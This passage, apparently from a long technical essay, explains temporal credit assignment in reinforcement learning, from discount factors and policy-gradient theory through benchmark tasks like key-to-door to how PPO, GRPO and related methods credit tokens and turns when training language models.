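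Having the agent make fewer decisions can ease the compromise. If it repeats each action k times, a discount of γ per decision amounts to γ^(1/k) per step of the environment. With γ at 0.95 and k at 10, the effective horizon is about 195 steps instead of 20. *Spectral Alignment in Forward-Backward Representations via Temporal Abstraction* (2026) found that, for the same horizon in the environment, a lower γ with more repetition consistently did better than a high γ without it. However, the agent can't react while it repeats an action.

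### The missing factor in the policy gradient

Policy-gradient methods add a complication. If the aim is to maximize the discounted return from the start of the episode, the exact gradient is

E[Σₜ γᵗ Q_γ(sₜ, aₜ) ∇θ log π(aₜ | sₜ)]

Q_γ is the average discounted return after the action, so it accounts for the delay between the decision and its rewards. The factor γᵗ accounts for the delay between the start of the episode and the decision. It gives late decisions less weight, the reverse of recency bias, because they affect only late rewards, which are heavily discounted when measured from the first step.

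In the key-to-door task with γ at 0.9, the return is 0.39 at the key and 1 at the door. The agent opens the door at step 9, where the factor γᵗ is also 0.39, so both decisions end up with the same weight. This is correct because the agent needs both to get the reward. Without γᵗ, opening the door has a weight of 1, so in this task discounting favors the later decision only if the algorithm leaves out the factor.

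Most policy gradient algorithms leave out the factor γ^t, which shrinks the update for a decision at step t. Nota and Thomas (2019) examined eight popular algorithms in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* and found that none applied the factor explicitly and only one of the eight accompanying papers mentioned the omission. Leaving it out makes practical sense because, with γ at 0.99, the factor at step 1,000 is about 1/23,000, and an agent that applied it would learn almost nothing from decisions that late.

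Whether omitting γᵗ is an error depends on the aim. *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Zhang, Laroche and colleagues, 2020) points out that if the aim is to maximize the undiscounted total, γᵗ is 1, so leaving it out changes nothing. The discount inside the value estimates then serves to make learning easier, though it adds some bias. On this reading, the algorithm follows an approximation to the undiscounted gradient. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) notes that researchers have often mistaken this approximation for the gradient of the discounted objective.

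Nota and Thomas prove that the update without γᵗ need not be the gradient of any function at all. Their counterexample is essentially the key-to-door task without the rooms in between. The agent makes two choices in a row and gets a reward of 1 only if it makes both correctly. The parameters θ₁ and θ₂ control the two choices through a sigmoid function σ, and the average pushes on them are

γσ′(θ₁)σ(θ₂) and σ(θ₁)σ′(θ₂)

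If the two pushes were the gradient of a smooth function, the push on θ₁ would change with θ₂ at the same rate as the push on θ₂ changes with θ₁. The rates are γσ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂) and σ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂), which differ whenever γ is below 1. So the pushes can't be the gradient of any smooth function, discounted or not.

An update can raise the expected return without being a gradient, and this one does, because both pushes point toward the reward. But Nota and Thomas also construct a task in which the update leads to the worst possible policy. It uses γ = 0 and a single parameter that sets the probability of action A in every state:

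- In the first state, A gives +1 and B gives −1.
- In the second state, A gives −2 and leads to +100 later, while B gives +2 and leads to −100.

Always choosing A maximizes both the immediate and the total reward. But the update without γᵗ gives the second state full weight while leaving out the ±100 reward that follows. The second state pushes the agent toward B twice as strongly as the first pushes it toward A, so the agent learns always to choose B. It gets −1 at the first step and −99 overall, the lowest possible value of each. With γᵗ included, only the first state would count, and the agent would learn to choose A.

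The example is artificial, but Nota and Thomas say that similar ones exist for γ of 0.99 or higher if the task is long enough. The example also depends on different states sharing a parameter, which is normal in neural networks. *Analysis of On-policy Policy Gradient Methods under the Distribution Mismatch* (2025) proves that when every state has its own parameters, the update without γᵗ still converges to the optimal return. In that case, omitting the factor changes only the size of each adjustment, not its direction. For other kinds of policy, the paper gives an error bound that shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1.

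These results seem to justify caution about low discount factors more than alarm about existing systems. Nota and Thomas's theorem covers the plain update with exact action values, so it does not automatically apply to methods that reuse old data or modify the gradient. They acknowledge that methods without the factor work well in practice, though nobody has fully explained why.

### Exponential and hyperbolic discounting

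Without γᵗ, the algorithm measures delay from each new decision instead of from the start of the episode. With exponential discounting, the agent's preference between two rewards still stays the same as time passes. The reward of 3 comes 90 steps after the reward of 1, so it is worth 3γ⁹⁰ times as much, however far away the two rewards are.

Experiments on people and animals suggest that they discount differently. A common description is *hyperbolic discounting*, which gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), where k sets how steeply its value falls. The weight drops quickly at first and then more slowly. This can produce a preference reversal. With k at 0.1, the two rewards have these values:

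| Time of the choice | Reward of 1 | Reward of 3, 90 steps later | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 steps before the smaller reward | 0.14 | 0.19 | Larger |
| 10 steps before the smaller reward | 0.50 | 0.27 | Smaller |

An agent that discounts this way would plan to wait for the larger reward and then abandon the plan as the smaller one came close.

Such reversals can be rational. Fedus and colleagues describe a stranger who offers someone $1 million today or $1.1 million tomorrow. Many people would take the money today because the stranger might not come back. If the offer were $1 million in 365 days or $1.1 million in 366, many would wait the extra day, since a stranger still willing to pay after a year would probably still be willing a day later.

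Discounting can be treated as a response to risk. A discount factor of γ gives the same values as no discounting in an environment where every step has a 1 − γ chance of ending the episode. An agent that takes a smaller, sooner reward at γ = 0.98 is therefore choosing as an undiscounted agent should when facing a 2 percent risk per step, and its choices don't show whether it is impatient or expects to be interrupted. If the risk is constant but unknown, and its possible values follow an exponential distribution, which makes low risks more likely than high ones, the correct discount is hyperbolic.

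Standard TD learning can't use hyperbolic discounting directly, because it needs to shrink the next state's value by the same factor at every step. Fedus and colleagues solve this with the identity

1/(1 + kt) = ∫₀¹ γᵏᵗ dγ

The hyperbolic weight is an average of exponential weights, so one neural network can learn separate value estimates for many discount factors at once, each with ordinary Q-learning, and combine them in a weighted sum. In a test environment where longer paths led to larger rewards but exposed the agent to an unknown risk for longer, the combined estimates of the paths' values had a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with 0.566 for the best single discount factor.

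They then added the method to Rainbow, a strong Q-learning agent, and it improved the scores on 14 of 19 Atari games. The improvement could have come from acting on hyperbolic values or just from learning about many horizons, so the researchers trained another version that learned all the value estimates but used a single discount factor to choose its actions. It did nearly as well. Predicting rewards over several horizons had apparently taught the network something useful about the games, so most of the benefit came from how the agent learned, not from a change in what it was trying to maximize.

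### How OpenAI Five's horizon grew

OpenAI raised γ while training OpenAI Five, a system that beat the world champions of the video game Dota 2 in April 2019. In Dota 2, two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, or around 20,000 decisions for each character. For an early version of the system, OpenAI raised γ from 0.998 to 0.9997, which lengthened the half-life from 46 seconds to about five minutes (OpenAI, 2018).

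The version that beat the champions came from a later training run. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that its effective horizon grew from 60 to 840 seconds. Each decision covers 0.133 seconds of game time, so γ rose from about 0.9978 to 0.99984, which made the final half-life almost ten minutes.

Throughout this run, λ stayed at 0.95, which on its own gives TD errors an effective reach of 20 decisions, or less than three seconds. The engineers made the period over which rewards counted 14 times as long without changing how quickly the credit from later TD errors faded. The system's value estimates had to account for rewards beyond that reach, as value estimates did for the walking robots of Schulman and colleagues.

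Changing γ affected both what the training favored and how noisy it was. With a horizon of 60 seconds, a victory 45 minutes away has practically no weight, and even at 840 seconds it has only about 4 percent of its full weight. The agents could learn long before the end of a game partly because they also received rewards for things like collecting resources and killing opponents. Early in training they favored large fights over building up resources, and later they learned to gather resources when they were behind. A longer horizon would encourage that change, but ten months of practice might also have encouraged it.

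More direct evidence comes from an experiment in which Berner and colleagues took an agent trained with a horizon of 180 seconds and continued its training with several different horizons. Longer horizons produced higher win rates against the original agent, with diminishing returns at the longest horizons, between 6 and 12 minutes. They started from a skilled agent because they didn't expect a beginner to plan that far ahead.

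The team later trained a second agent from scratch, raising its horizon from 180 to only 360 seconds, and it won more than 98 percent of its games against the final OpenAI Five. Berner and colleagues concluded that OpenAI Five's further increase from 360 to 840 seconds had not been important. The second agent had the advantage of training in the finished environment from the beginning, so its success doesn't show that 360 seconds is the better setting.

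## Do learners in simulated tasks miss decisions made long before reward?

OpenAI Five made thousands of decisions per game, so researchers can't tell from its training which early ones went uncredited, or why. They study this in much smaller simulated tasks, where they know which early decision matters and can vary the delay before its reward. Learners in these tasks often miss the early decision, for three separate reasons. Discounting can make a distant reward count too little, value estimates can take too long to spread back from it, and unrelated rewards in between can hide the decision's effect in noise. More training can in principle fix the slow spread and the noise, but not the discounting.

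### The umbrella task and the discounting chain

*Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) presents a collection of small tasks that each test a particular ability. In the umbrella task, the agent decides in the morning whether to take an umbrella. It then receives rewards unrelated to the umbrella throughout the day, and in the evening gets a reward that depends on its choice. The day lasts between 1 and 100 steps, and the agent has 1,000 episodes to learn.

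The unrelated rewards make the choice hard to evaluate even without discounting. Suppose the right choice raises the final reward by 2, and each step of the day adds or subtracts 1 at random. With 9 such steps, the agent needs about 36 episodes before the difference between the two choices' average returns is twice its standard error. With 99 steps, it needs about 400. *Adaptive Pairwise Weights for Temporal Credit Assignment* (Zheng, Vuorio and colleagues, 2021) gives the general rule that if each of the T − 1 rewards in between has variance σ², together they add (T − 1)σ² to the variance of the credit for the first choice. The expected update is still correct, so this noise doesn't favor late decisions on average. Accurate value estimates would remove most of it, but the agent has to learn those estimates from the same noisy rewards.

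Another task in the collection, the discounting chain, offers rewards after different delays. It is meant to expose problems with the discounting horizon.

Zheng and colleagues ran both tasks for 100,000 episodes with A2C, a standard policy-gradient algorithm with learned value estimates, and with their own method, which uses an additional neural network to learn how much weight each later reward should get. The network takes the situation at the decision, the situation at the reward and the time between them, and outputs a weight between 0 and 1. Another version applies the weights to TD errors instead of rewards. The scores below are total regret, the reward lost compared with the best policy.

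| Method | Discounting chain | Umbrella task |
|---|---|---|
| A2C | 3,554 | 38,050 |
| A2C with redistributed rewards | 3,548 | 38,083 |
| Learned weights on TD errors | 1,040 | 37,973 |
| Learned weights on rewards | 161 | 38,168 |

Learned reward weights removed about 95 percent of the regret in the discounting chain but made almost no difference in the umbrella task. This supports treating discounting and noise as separate problems. The results probably differ because the network can easily give a distant reward more weight, but learning which rewards to ignore requires comparing policies by their ordinary returns, which contain the noise.

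Osband and colleagues report that DQN, a standard algorithm that combines Q-learning with a neural network, did quite well on credit assignment in the collection. But its credit assignment score also covers easier tasks, such as catching a falling block and balancing a pole.

### Apples between the key and the door

In the key-to-door example, the rooms between the key and the door were empty. *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) introduced a version in which the agent can collect apples on the way, and each apple gives a reward whether or not the agent has the key. This makes the task a more elaborate umbrella problem.

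Zheng and colleagues gave the agent 15 steps to find the key, 90 to collect apples and 15 to open the door, which gave a reward of 10. The apples gave random rewards, whose average and variance the researchers varied. They also set some weights by hand, which credited actions near the key with the reward at the door but not with the apples, and elsewhere discounted rewards steeply, by a factor of 0.92 per step. The agent using these weights learned fastest. The agent that learned how to weight rewards generally came second at collecting the reward at the door, and its weights largely resembled those set by hand.

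The handwritten weights show why a single discount factor is a poor compromise in this task. Steep discounting helps the agent learn to pick up apples because it removes noise from later apples. But the same discount would give picking up the key almost no credit for the door, since 0.92⁹⁰ is about 0.0006.

In *Would I have gotten that reward?*, Meulemans, Schug and colleagues (2023) reduced the task to a one-dimensional track and varied its length. The agent can pick up the key only at the first step, then passes apples of varying value before opening the door to a treasure. There is no discounting, so a longer track is harder because it has more apple rewards.

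The researchers could calculate the true policy gradient for this track, which let them measure each method's signal-to-noise ratio. This ratio is the squared size of the true gradient divided by the average squared error of the estimate. Hung and colleagues had shown that it falls in inverse proportion to the distance between key and door for REINFORCE, which weights each action by the plain return that follows it. Meulemans and colleagues found the same trend in all the existing methods they tested, and agents trained with those methods collected the treasure less often as the distance grew. The ratio stayed fairly steady for their own method, COCOA (counterfactual contribution analysis).

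### How COCOA assigns credit

COCOA replaces weights based on time with an estimate of how much an action changed the chance of a particular reward. For an action a in state s and a later rewarding outcome u, such as getting the treasure, the *contribution coefficient* is

w(s, a, u) = p(a | s, u) / π(a | s) − 1

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks the action, and p(a | s, u) is the probability that the agent took it, given that outcome u happened later. If the action makes the outcome more likely, p is higher than π and the coefficient is positive. If the action doesn't change the outcome's probability, p equals π and the coefficient is 0.

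The algorithm works as follows:

1. The agent runs episodes with its current policy and records its states, actions and rewards.
2. A neural network learns to predict, from a state and a later rewarding outcome, which action the agent took in that state.
3. The algorithm divides the network's probability for each action by the policy's probability and subtracts 1.
4. It multiplies every later reward by the matching coefficient and adds up the results for each available action, including those the agent didn't take. These sums determine how the policy changes. An immediate reward simply goes to the action that produced it.

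Suppose the agent takes the key half the time. It took the key in every episode that ended with the treasure, so the treasure's coefficient is 1/0.5 − 1 = 1 for taking the key and 0/0.5 − 1 = −1 for leaving it. The agent is equally likely to have taken the key whether or not it later finds an apple, so both coefficients for apples are 0. Only the treasure therefore changes the policy's choice about the key, whether the door is 10 steps away or 100.

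This is why the signal-to-noise ratio does not fall. More apples make the return noisier, but their coefficients stay at 0, and a longer track doesn't make it harder to infer from the treasure that the agent took the key. A value estimate, by contrast, becomes harder to learn with each additional random apple because it has to predict the sum of all later rewards.

At a distance of 100, COCOA with exact coefficients solved the task almost immediately, as did a policy gradient with exact action values. REINFORCE did not learn to pick up the key consistently in the available episodes. When the methods had to learn their coefficients or values, COCOA needed the fewest episodes. Wrong coefficients can bias the update, but COCOA's signal-to-noise ratio stayed higher than that of the other methods even when the researchers made its coefficients considerably wrong.

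However, COCOA performed noticeably worse when one kind of apple gave the same reward as the treasure and the network received only the size of the reward, because it couldn't distinguish the two. A version that also learned features of the rewarding object avoided this problem.

Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019) proposed COCOA's predecessor in *Hindsight Credit Assignment* and tested it on a task where the first decision matters most although it is furthest from the reward. Their method calculates how much an action contributes to reaching a later *state*, rather than a reward. In the key-to-door task, the state includes whether the agent is holding the key, so every later state with the key in hand implies that the agent took it. The method therefore credits taking the key with all the apples as well as the treasure. At a distance of 100, it did barely better than REINFORCE, even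 with exact coefficients. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a slightly simplified version of the method is identical to REINFORCE if every sequence of actions leads to a different state. Camera images and other detailed observations come close to this condition.

The agent's own later behavior can also add noise. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) introduced tasks that mix several problems, so that rewards for one arrive while the agent is working on another. Meulemans and colleagues used a simplified version in which the returns vary mainly because the agent still makes mistakes on later problems. COCOA learned that choices on one problem contribute only to that problem's rewards, and again outperformed the other methods.

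### Moving value or reward back in time

Other methods keep the ordinary update but move the reward closer to the decision. Hung and colleagues' *temporal value transport* gives the agent an external memory. When the agent retrieves an earlier event, the algorithm adds value from the present to that event. If the agent recalls picking up the key when it reaches the door, the algorithm can credit that action without passing the value back through every apple. But the method uses retrieval as a proxy for causation, and the agent might recall an event that had no effect or fail to recall one that did.

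*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) redistributes the reward instead. A recurrent neural network learns to predict the return from the whole sequence of states and actions, and the algorithm moves reward to the steps that change the prediction. In a successful episode of the original key-to-door example, the correct prediction rises at the key and again at the door. These increases equal the TD errors from correct value estimates, but the network learns them from complete episodes, so the information doesn't have to travel back one step at a time.

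In an experiment with delays from 10 to 50 steps, RUDDER's learning time barely changed as the delay grew. With a delay of 10, Monte Carlo learning took about 3 times as long as RUDDER and Q-learning about 19 times as long. With a delay of 35, those ratios rose to about 13 and 100.

The variation between runs suggests that the two slower methods were slow for different reasons. At a delay of 10, Q-learning's learning times varied by about 2 percent of their average, compared with 69 percent for Monte Carlo learning. Q-learning passes value back step by step, which takes about as long in every run, while Monte Carlo learning depends much more on chance because it learns from noisy returns.

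These methods do not have an advantage on every task. In Zheng and colleagues' key-to-door experiments, neither temporal value transport nor a redistribution method inspired by RUDDER learned quickly. The researchers used the published code for temporal value transport but had to write their own version of redistribution, so the redistribution result is weaker evidence about RUDDER itself.

### Isolating the backward spread

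RUDDER's experiment compares methods that differ in several ways. A chain task in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) is a cleaner test of how fast credit for a reward reaches earlier steps. The chain has 5 to 25 steps. At each step, the agent can continue without a reward or take a shortcut, which ends the episode with an immediate reward. Reaching the end gives a reward of 1.

Even after discounting, the shortcut is always worth less than half as much as continuing to the end. There are no random rewards to add noise. Each run also starts with one successful episode, so the agent doesn't have to discover the reward at the end by chance. The main remaining difficulty is getting credit back to the first step before the agent settles on the shortcut.

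The paper predicts that TD methods will need a number of value updates proportional to the chain's length, and that their success will fall sharply on longer chains because the shortcut gives an immediate reward. The earlier example with the tool and two exits has the same problem. A method that directly compares the full returns of alternative actions should be able to credit the first step after a few episodes.

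### Remembering an event and crediting an action

An agent may also fail because it has forgotten what happened. It has to remember a clue from the start of an episode to use it later, and it separately has to credit the action of looking for the clue to learn that looking was worthwhile.

The Behaviour Suite includes a task that tests only memory. The agent sees one of two signals at the first step and has to repeat it at the last. The reward comes immediately after the answer, so no action has a delayed effect. A recurrent agent did well when the task lasted up to 30 steps, but dropped to chance when it was longer. Osband and colleagues trace this limit to the training procedure, which passed errors back through the network's memory for only 30 steps.

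*When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) defines the two requirements separately. *Memory length* is how far back an agent has to remember. *Credit assignment length* is how many future steps it takes before the best action earns more total reward than the alternatives. In the key-to-door task, the credit assignment length for picking up the key is the number of steps from there to the door.

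They then built two nearly identical mazes. In both, the agent goes down a long corridor and has to turn toward the correct goal at the end. It loses a little reward whenever it falls behind in the corridor. In the passive maze, the agent sees at the start which goal is correct and only has to remember it. Wrong moves reduce its reward immediately, so the credit assignment length is 1. In the active maze, the agent first has to take one step backward to see which goal is correct, and that step brings no benefit until the end.

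In the passive maze, agents with a Transformer, the type of network used in language models, succeeded at every length up to 1,500 steps, while agents with an LSTM, an older recurrent network, began to fail at 250. In the active maze, both failed at 250. The Transformer agents could remember the information long enough and could reach the end of the corridor, so they probably failed to credit the step backward for the later reward. Both types also struggled in a key-to-door task at 250 steps. Larger Transformers did better at distances of around 100 steps but not at the longest ones.

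This experiment doesn't show why the credit was missing. The agents' discount factor was 0.99, which reduces a reward 250 steps away to about 8 percent of its value. In the mazes, they also used a one-step form of Q-learning, so value may also have spread too slowly back to earlier steps. Random rewards are a less likely explanation there, because the corridor's penalties follow a fixed rule. An experiment with γ at 1 and full returns would help separate the remaining causes.

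Ni and colleagues also found that many existing benchmarks meant to test either long-term memory or credit assignment require both or neither. Many common tasks, including Atari games and simulated robot control, give mostly immediate rewards, so good scores on them are weak evidence that an algorithm can credit an action taken hundreds of steps before its reward.

### Longer tasks in 2026

Recent experiments use richer environments. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) uses Crafter, a survival game in which players gather materials and make tools that let them make better tools. The researchers moved all the rewards for technology to the end of the episode. PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, could not learn the task even with a recurrent network. Two methods that redistribute the final reward did learn. One of them, LaRe, performed close to the paper's own method at a horizon of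 150 but only about half as well at 1,000. A longer horizon increases discounting, slows the backward spread of reward information and adds irrelevant actions, so the experiment shows the combined effect of these problems but not which one contributes most.

*VitaBench* (2026) tests agents that manage a memory over a series of episodes, where a decision about what to keep may matter only several episodes later. A network scored 208.2 when its training target included consequences up to the end of the series, but 55.5 when the target included only the next episode. Because the architecture stayed the same, this is good evidence that cutting off later consequences causes the loss, much as a very low discount factor would. The training didn't have to simulate every alternative future, since a version that tried three continuations from only the most sensitive half of the decisions scored 216.3.

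Some new methods also no longer assign credit to every step before a reward. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) marks particular steps as causes and gives no credit to the steps between them. Its basic test for causes counts how often events occur, which makes it easy to check but less general than COCOA's learned model.

Researchers have also begun to apply hindsight and counterfactual methods to language-model agents. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) warns that knowing an episode's outcome isn't enough to separate luck from causal contribution. COCOA learns its coefficients from many episodes, so lucky coincidences tend to average out. Some of the newer methods instead have a language model estimate how a single episode would have gone if the agent had acted differently. They usually don't run the alternative, so the credit they assign is only as reliable as the model's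 estimate.

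## How far back does reward reach when language models are trained?

When developers train a language model with reinforcement learning, each decision is usually the choice of the next token, a word or piece of a word. The situation at each step is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. On a math problem, the model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers. A program then checks the answer and gives a single reward, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

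Language models also work as agents that search the web or operate other software. In each turn of a run, the model writes a message that calls a tool, and the tool returns a result. A run may have dozens of turns, but the reward still usually comes once, at the end.

Two of the three obstacles from the simulated tasks are mostly absent here. Nearly all software frameworks for training language models set γ to 1, according to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), so delay doesn't shrink the final reward. There are also no unrelated rewards along the way. The noise in the umbrella task grew with every step, but a single reward of 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, however many tokens come before it. The third obstacle, the slow backward spread of value estimates, affects only the algorithms that learn them.

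### PPO and GRPO

PPO trains a value model alongside the language model. It typically uses generalized advantage estimation (GAE) to credit each token and a λ-return as the target for each value estimate. In that target, the real reward has a weight of about λ^(T−t), where T − t is the number of tokens left. At the common setting of λ = 0.95, this weight is about 0.006 when 100 tokens are left and practically zero when 1,000 are left. The rest of the target comes from the value estimates for later tokens, so in a response of several thousand tokens, the reward's effect has to move back through these estimates in stages of roughly 20 tokens.

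GRPO (group relative policy optimization) avoids this problem by not using a value model, which also saves memory. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a turning point for training models to reason. The language model writes several responses to the same prompt. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. The result is the credit for every token in that response. If two of eight responses are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each token gets a credit of 1.73 in a correct response and −0.58 in a wrong one.

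When a response gets one reward at its end and there is no discount, the return is the same from every token. GRPO credits each token with this Monte Carlo return, measured against a single baseline for the whole response. The first token therefore gets as much credit as the last, so GRPO has no built-in recency bias.

However, *ProCAP* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out that flat credit rewards harmful turns in successful runs and penalizes useful turns in failed ones. If a model makes a mistake, notices it and recovers, the update makes both the mistake and the recovery more likely. This tends to correct itself over many responses, because a real mistake occurs more often in failed runs. But with only eight responses per prompt, the credit is noisy, and if all eight succeed or all eight fail, the model learns nothing from them.

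### Why PPO failed at long reasoning

*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) investigates why PPO did badly when models had to reason at length. The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter model on problems from AIME, a difficult American high-school mathematics competition. Soon after training began, the model's responses became much shorter and its accuracy fell. The researchers blamed two faults in the value model.

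One problem was that developers often initialize the value model from a reward model, which has learned to score finished responses and tends to give unfinished ones lower scores. As the response grows, the value estimates rise simply because the text is more complete, and every rise produces a positive TD error. Early tokens have more of these rises ahead of them, so they get the most unearned credit. Yuan and colleagues blame this bias toward early tokens, the opposite of recency bias, for the shrinking responses. To correct it, they trained the value model on responses from the unchanged starting model, using full returns, before reinforcement learning began. Response length then stopped collapsing.

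The other fault was the decay of the reward in the value targets. The researchers split λ in two to fix this. They set it to 1 for the value targets, so that every estimate learns directly from the final reward, and kept it below 1 for the credit that changes the policy. They call the combination of both fixes VC-PPO, for value-calibrated PPO. These are its AIME scores, with GRPO and ordinary PPO for comparison, in experiments with a context limit of about 8,000 tokens:

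| Method | λ for value targets | λ for policy credit | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.95 | 0.95 | 5.6 |
| GRPO | None | None | 35.8 |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 0.9 | 34.3 |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 0.95 | 41.3 |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 0.99 | 41.9 |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 1 | 29.4 |

The last four rows are good evidence that the policy does better with λ somewhat below 1. As with the simulated robots, a shorter reach reduces noise and does little harm where the value estimates are accurate. Even λ = 0.9, with a reach of only about ten tokens, did better than λ = 1.

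The evidence about decay in the value targets is weaker. Yuan and colleagues also report a score of 29.4 for VC-PPO "without Decoupled-GAE", that is, without the split in λ. That version's AIME results and its score on a set of science questions are identical to those in the row where both λs are 1, so it apparently used 1 for both. If so, its value targets didn't decay, and the drop from 41.9 to 29.4 measures the effect of noisy policy credit.

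The rise from 5.6 to 29.4 doesn't isolate the effect of the decay either, because it combines a better starting point for the value model with a change in both λs. A run with a pretrained value model and λ = 0.95 throughout would separate the two faults, but the published results don't include one. The starting point clearly mattered, since after 100 steps of reinforcement learning the score was 20.6 with 50 steps of value pretraining, 30.1 with 100 and 25.1 with 150. The arithmetic of the decay is not in doubt, but these experiments don't show how much of PPO's failure the decay caused.

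With a limit of 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO scored 48.8 and GRPO 38.9. GRPO already gives early tokens full credit, so VC-PPO probably scored higher because it distinguishes useful tokens from useless ones.

### How discounting taxes long runs

In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how γ affects agents. Their main environment was AppWorld, where an agent completes everyday tasks across simulated apps in up to 50 turns, and automatic checks decide whether it has succeeded. Their method, ProCredit, also runs these checks after every turn and gives a small reward for each new check the agent passes. It then calculates the return from each turn onward and compares it with the average over all turns in all attempts at the task. It adds the result to a comparison of whole attempts much like GRPO's.

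In one example, the agent has to change three alarms. A successful run has five turns: reading the list of alarms, changing each of the three, and declaring the task complete. With γ = 1, the returns are 1.5, 1.5, 1.33, 1.17 and 1. As long as no turn undoes earlier progress, early turns get at least as much credit as later ones. Any extra credit comes from there being more reward still to come, not necessarily from the early turns mattering more.

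With γ = 0.95, the final reward counts for less the earlier a turn comes. Leaving aside the small rewards for progress, a final reward of 1 gives the first turn a return of 0.70 in an 8-turn run, 0.46 in a 16-turn run and 0.08 in a 50-turn run. The last turn gets 1 in all three. Ma, Zhu and colleagues prove that an extra turn that changes nothing reduces the return of every earlier turn by a fraction 1 − γ, here 5 percent, of the rewards still to come. They call this a "length tax". The delay reduces earlier returns by the same fraction even if the agent spends the turn reading instructions it needs.

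Raising γ from 0.95 to 1, which removes the discount, increased task completion from 68.5 to 71.5 percent for a 4-billion-parameter model, from 68.2 to 78.2 percent for a 9-billion-parameter model, and from 65.1 to 78.7 percent for a 35-billion-parameter model. Each figure averages three training runs. The smallest model's gain of 3 points is not much larger than the variation between runs, but the larger models' gains are more convincing. GiGPO, an earlier method that normally uses γ = 0.95, also improved at the two larger sizes without the discount.

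The researchers sorted the tasks by difficulty for the two smaller models:

| Model and tasks | Turns with γ = 1 | Turns with γ = 0.95 | Success with γ = 1 (%) | Success with γ = 0.95 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, easy | 18.4 | 15.5 | 93.3 | 92.6 |
| 4 billion, medium | 23.9 | 20.2 | 73.8 | 69.0 |
| 4 billion, hard | 33.7 | 29.3 | 20.2 | 17.9 |
| 9 billion, easy | 16.4 | 14.0 | 95.2 | 88.6 |
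| 9 billion, medium | 21.5 | 18.0 | 78.7 | 64.8 |
| 9 billion, hard | 31.2 | 24.1 | 19.4 | 9.8 |

Discounting shortened the runs at every level of difficulty, and most of the lost successes were on medium and hard tasks. The larger of these two models also lost almost 7 points on easy tasks, so the harm wasn't confined to tasks that need many turns.

A discount lowers the credit of early turns compared with late ones in the same run, and of long runs compared with short ones. The first effect alone doesn't teach the agent to avoid its opening moves. Suppose that every run takes 16 turns and succeeds. With γ = 0.95, the average return over all the turns is 0.70, and subtracting that average gives the first turn a credit of −0.24 and the last +0.30. The first turn would get −0.24 whatever the agent did in it, so the resulting updates cancel on average.

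Differences in length don't cancel. An opening that leads to success in 8 turns gets 0.70, and one that leads to success in 16 turns gets 0.46. The difference of 0.24 is about half the 0.46 that separates a 16-turn success from a failure, so a quick but less reliable approach can look better than a thorough one. The first effect matters too, because at the first turn of a 16-turn attempt, the difference between success and failure is less than half its full size.

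To measure the preference for short attempts, Ma, Zhu and colleagues examined training records for tasks on which all of the agent's attempts in a group succeeded. With γ = 0.95, the shortest attempt had the highest average credit in 92 to 94 percent of these groups. When they recalculated the credit for the same attempts with γ = 1, this fell to between 5 and 16 percent.

They also trained agents with the discount applied only in groups where every attempt succeeded. In such groups, the discount can't help the agent tell success from failure, but it still rewards finishing early. The two larger models each scored more than 4 points lower than they did with no discounting, while the smallest model's score didn't drop. A preference for brevity therefore explains part of the loss. The rest came from discounting in groups that included failures, where the weaker credit for early turns may also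 have contributed.

Favoring shorter runs can be useful. In *GEM* (2025), a language model guessed a number between 1 and 50 and was told after each guess whether the number was higher or lower. Smaller values of γ pushed it toward binary search, the most efficient strategy, which takes about 5.6 guesses. *IterResearch* (2025) reports that mild discounting, with γ at 0.995, shortened the runs of research agents by 5.7 percent. At that setting, a reward 20 turns away keeps 90 percent of its value, compared with 36 percent when γ is 0.95. Discounting works well in the guessing game because the shortest strategy is also the best one, which is not true of hard tasks in AppWorld.

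### Traces without a value model

GRPO can also use eligibility traces from older methods. *GRPO-λ* (Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues, 2025) does this without a value model. Since GRPO has no TD errors, the method uses the response's group advantage in their place at every token. With λ = 0, it is the same as GRPO.

The substitution has an odd consequence. Real TD errors are close to zero at most tokens if the value estimates are good, but the group advantage is the same number everywhere, and each token collects a share of it from every later token. With λ = 0.99, a token far from the end collects 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, or about 100 times the advantage, while the last token collects it only once. So a trace that fades with distance ends up giving the final tokens the least total weight. Mou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Successor Eligibility Traces for RLVR*, also suggest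 that such traces may favor earlier tokens. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, such as checked answers.)

Parthasarathi and colleagues also tried a version that adds weight at the beginning of the response. For a response of 1,000 tokens, the formulas give these multiples of the group advantage, before any limits on the size of the update:

| Method | First token | Middle token | Last token |
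|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO-λ, ordinary trace, λ = 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 1 |
| GRPO-λ, extra weight at the beginning, λ = 0.99 | 1,000 | 99 | 1 |
| Selective traces, λ = 0.9, selected tokens | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Selective traces, λ = 0.9, other tokens | 1 | 1 | 1 |

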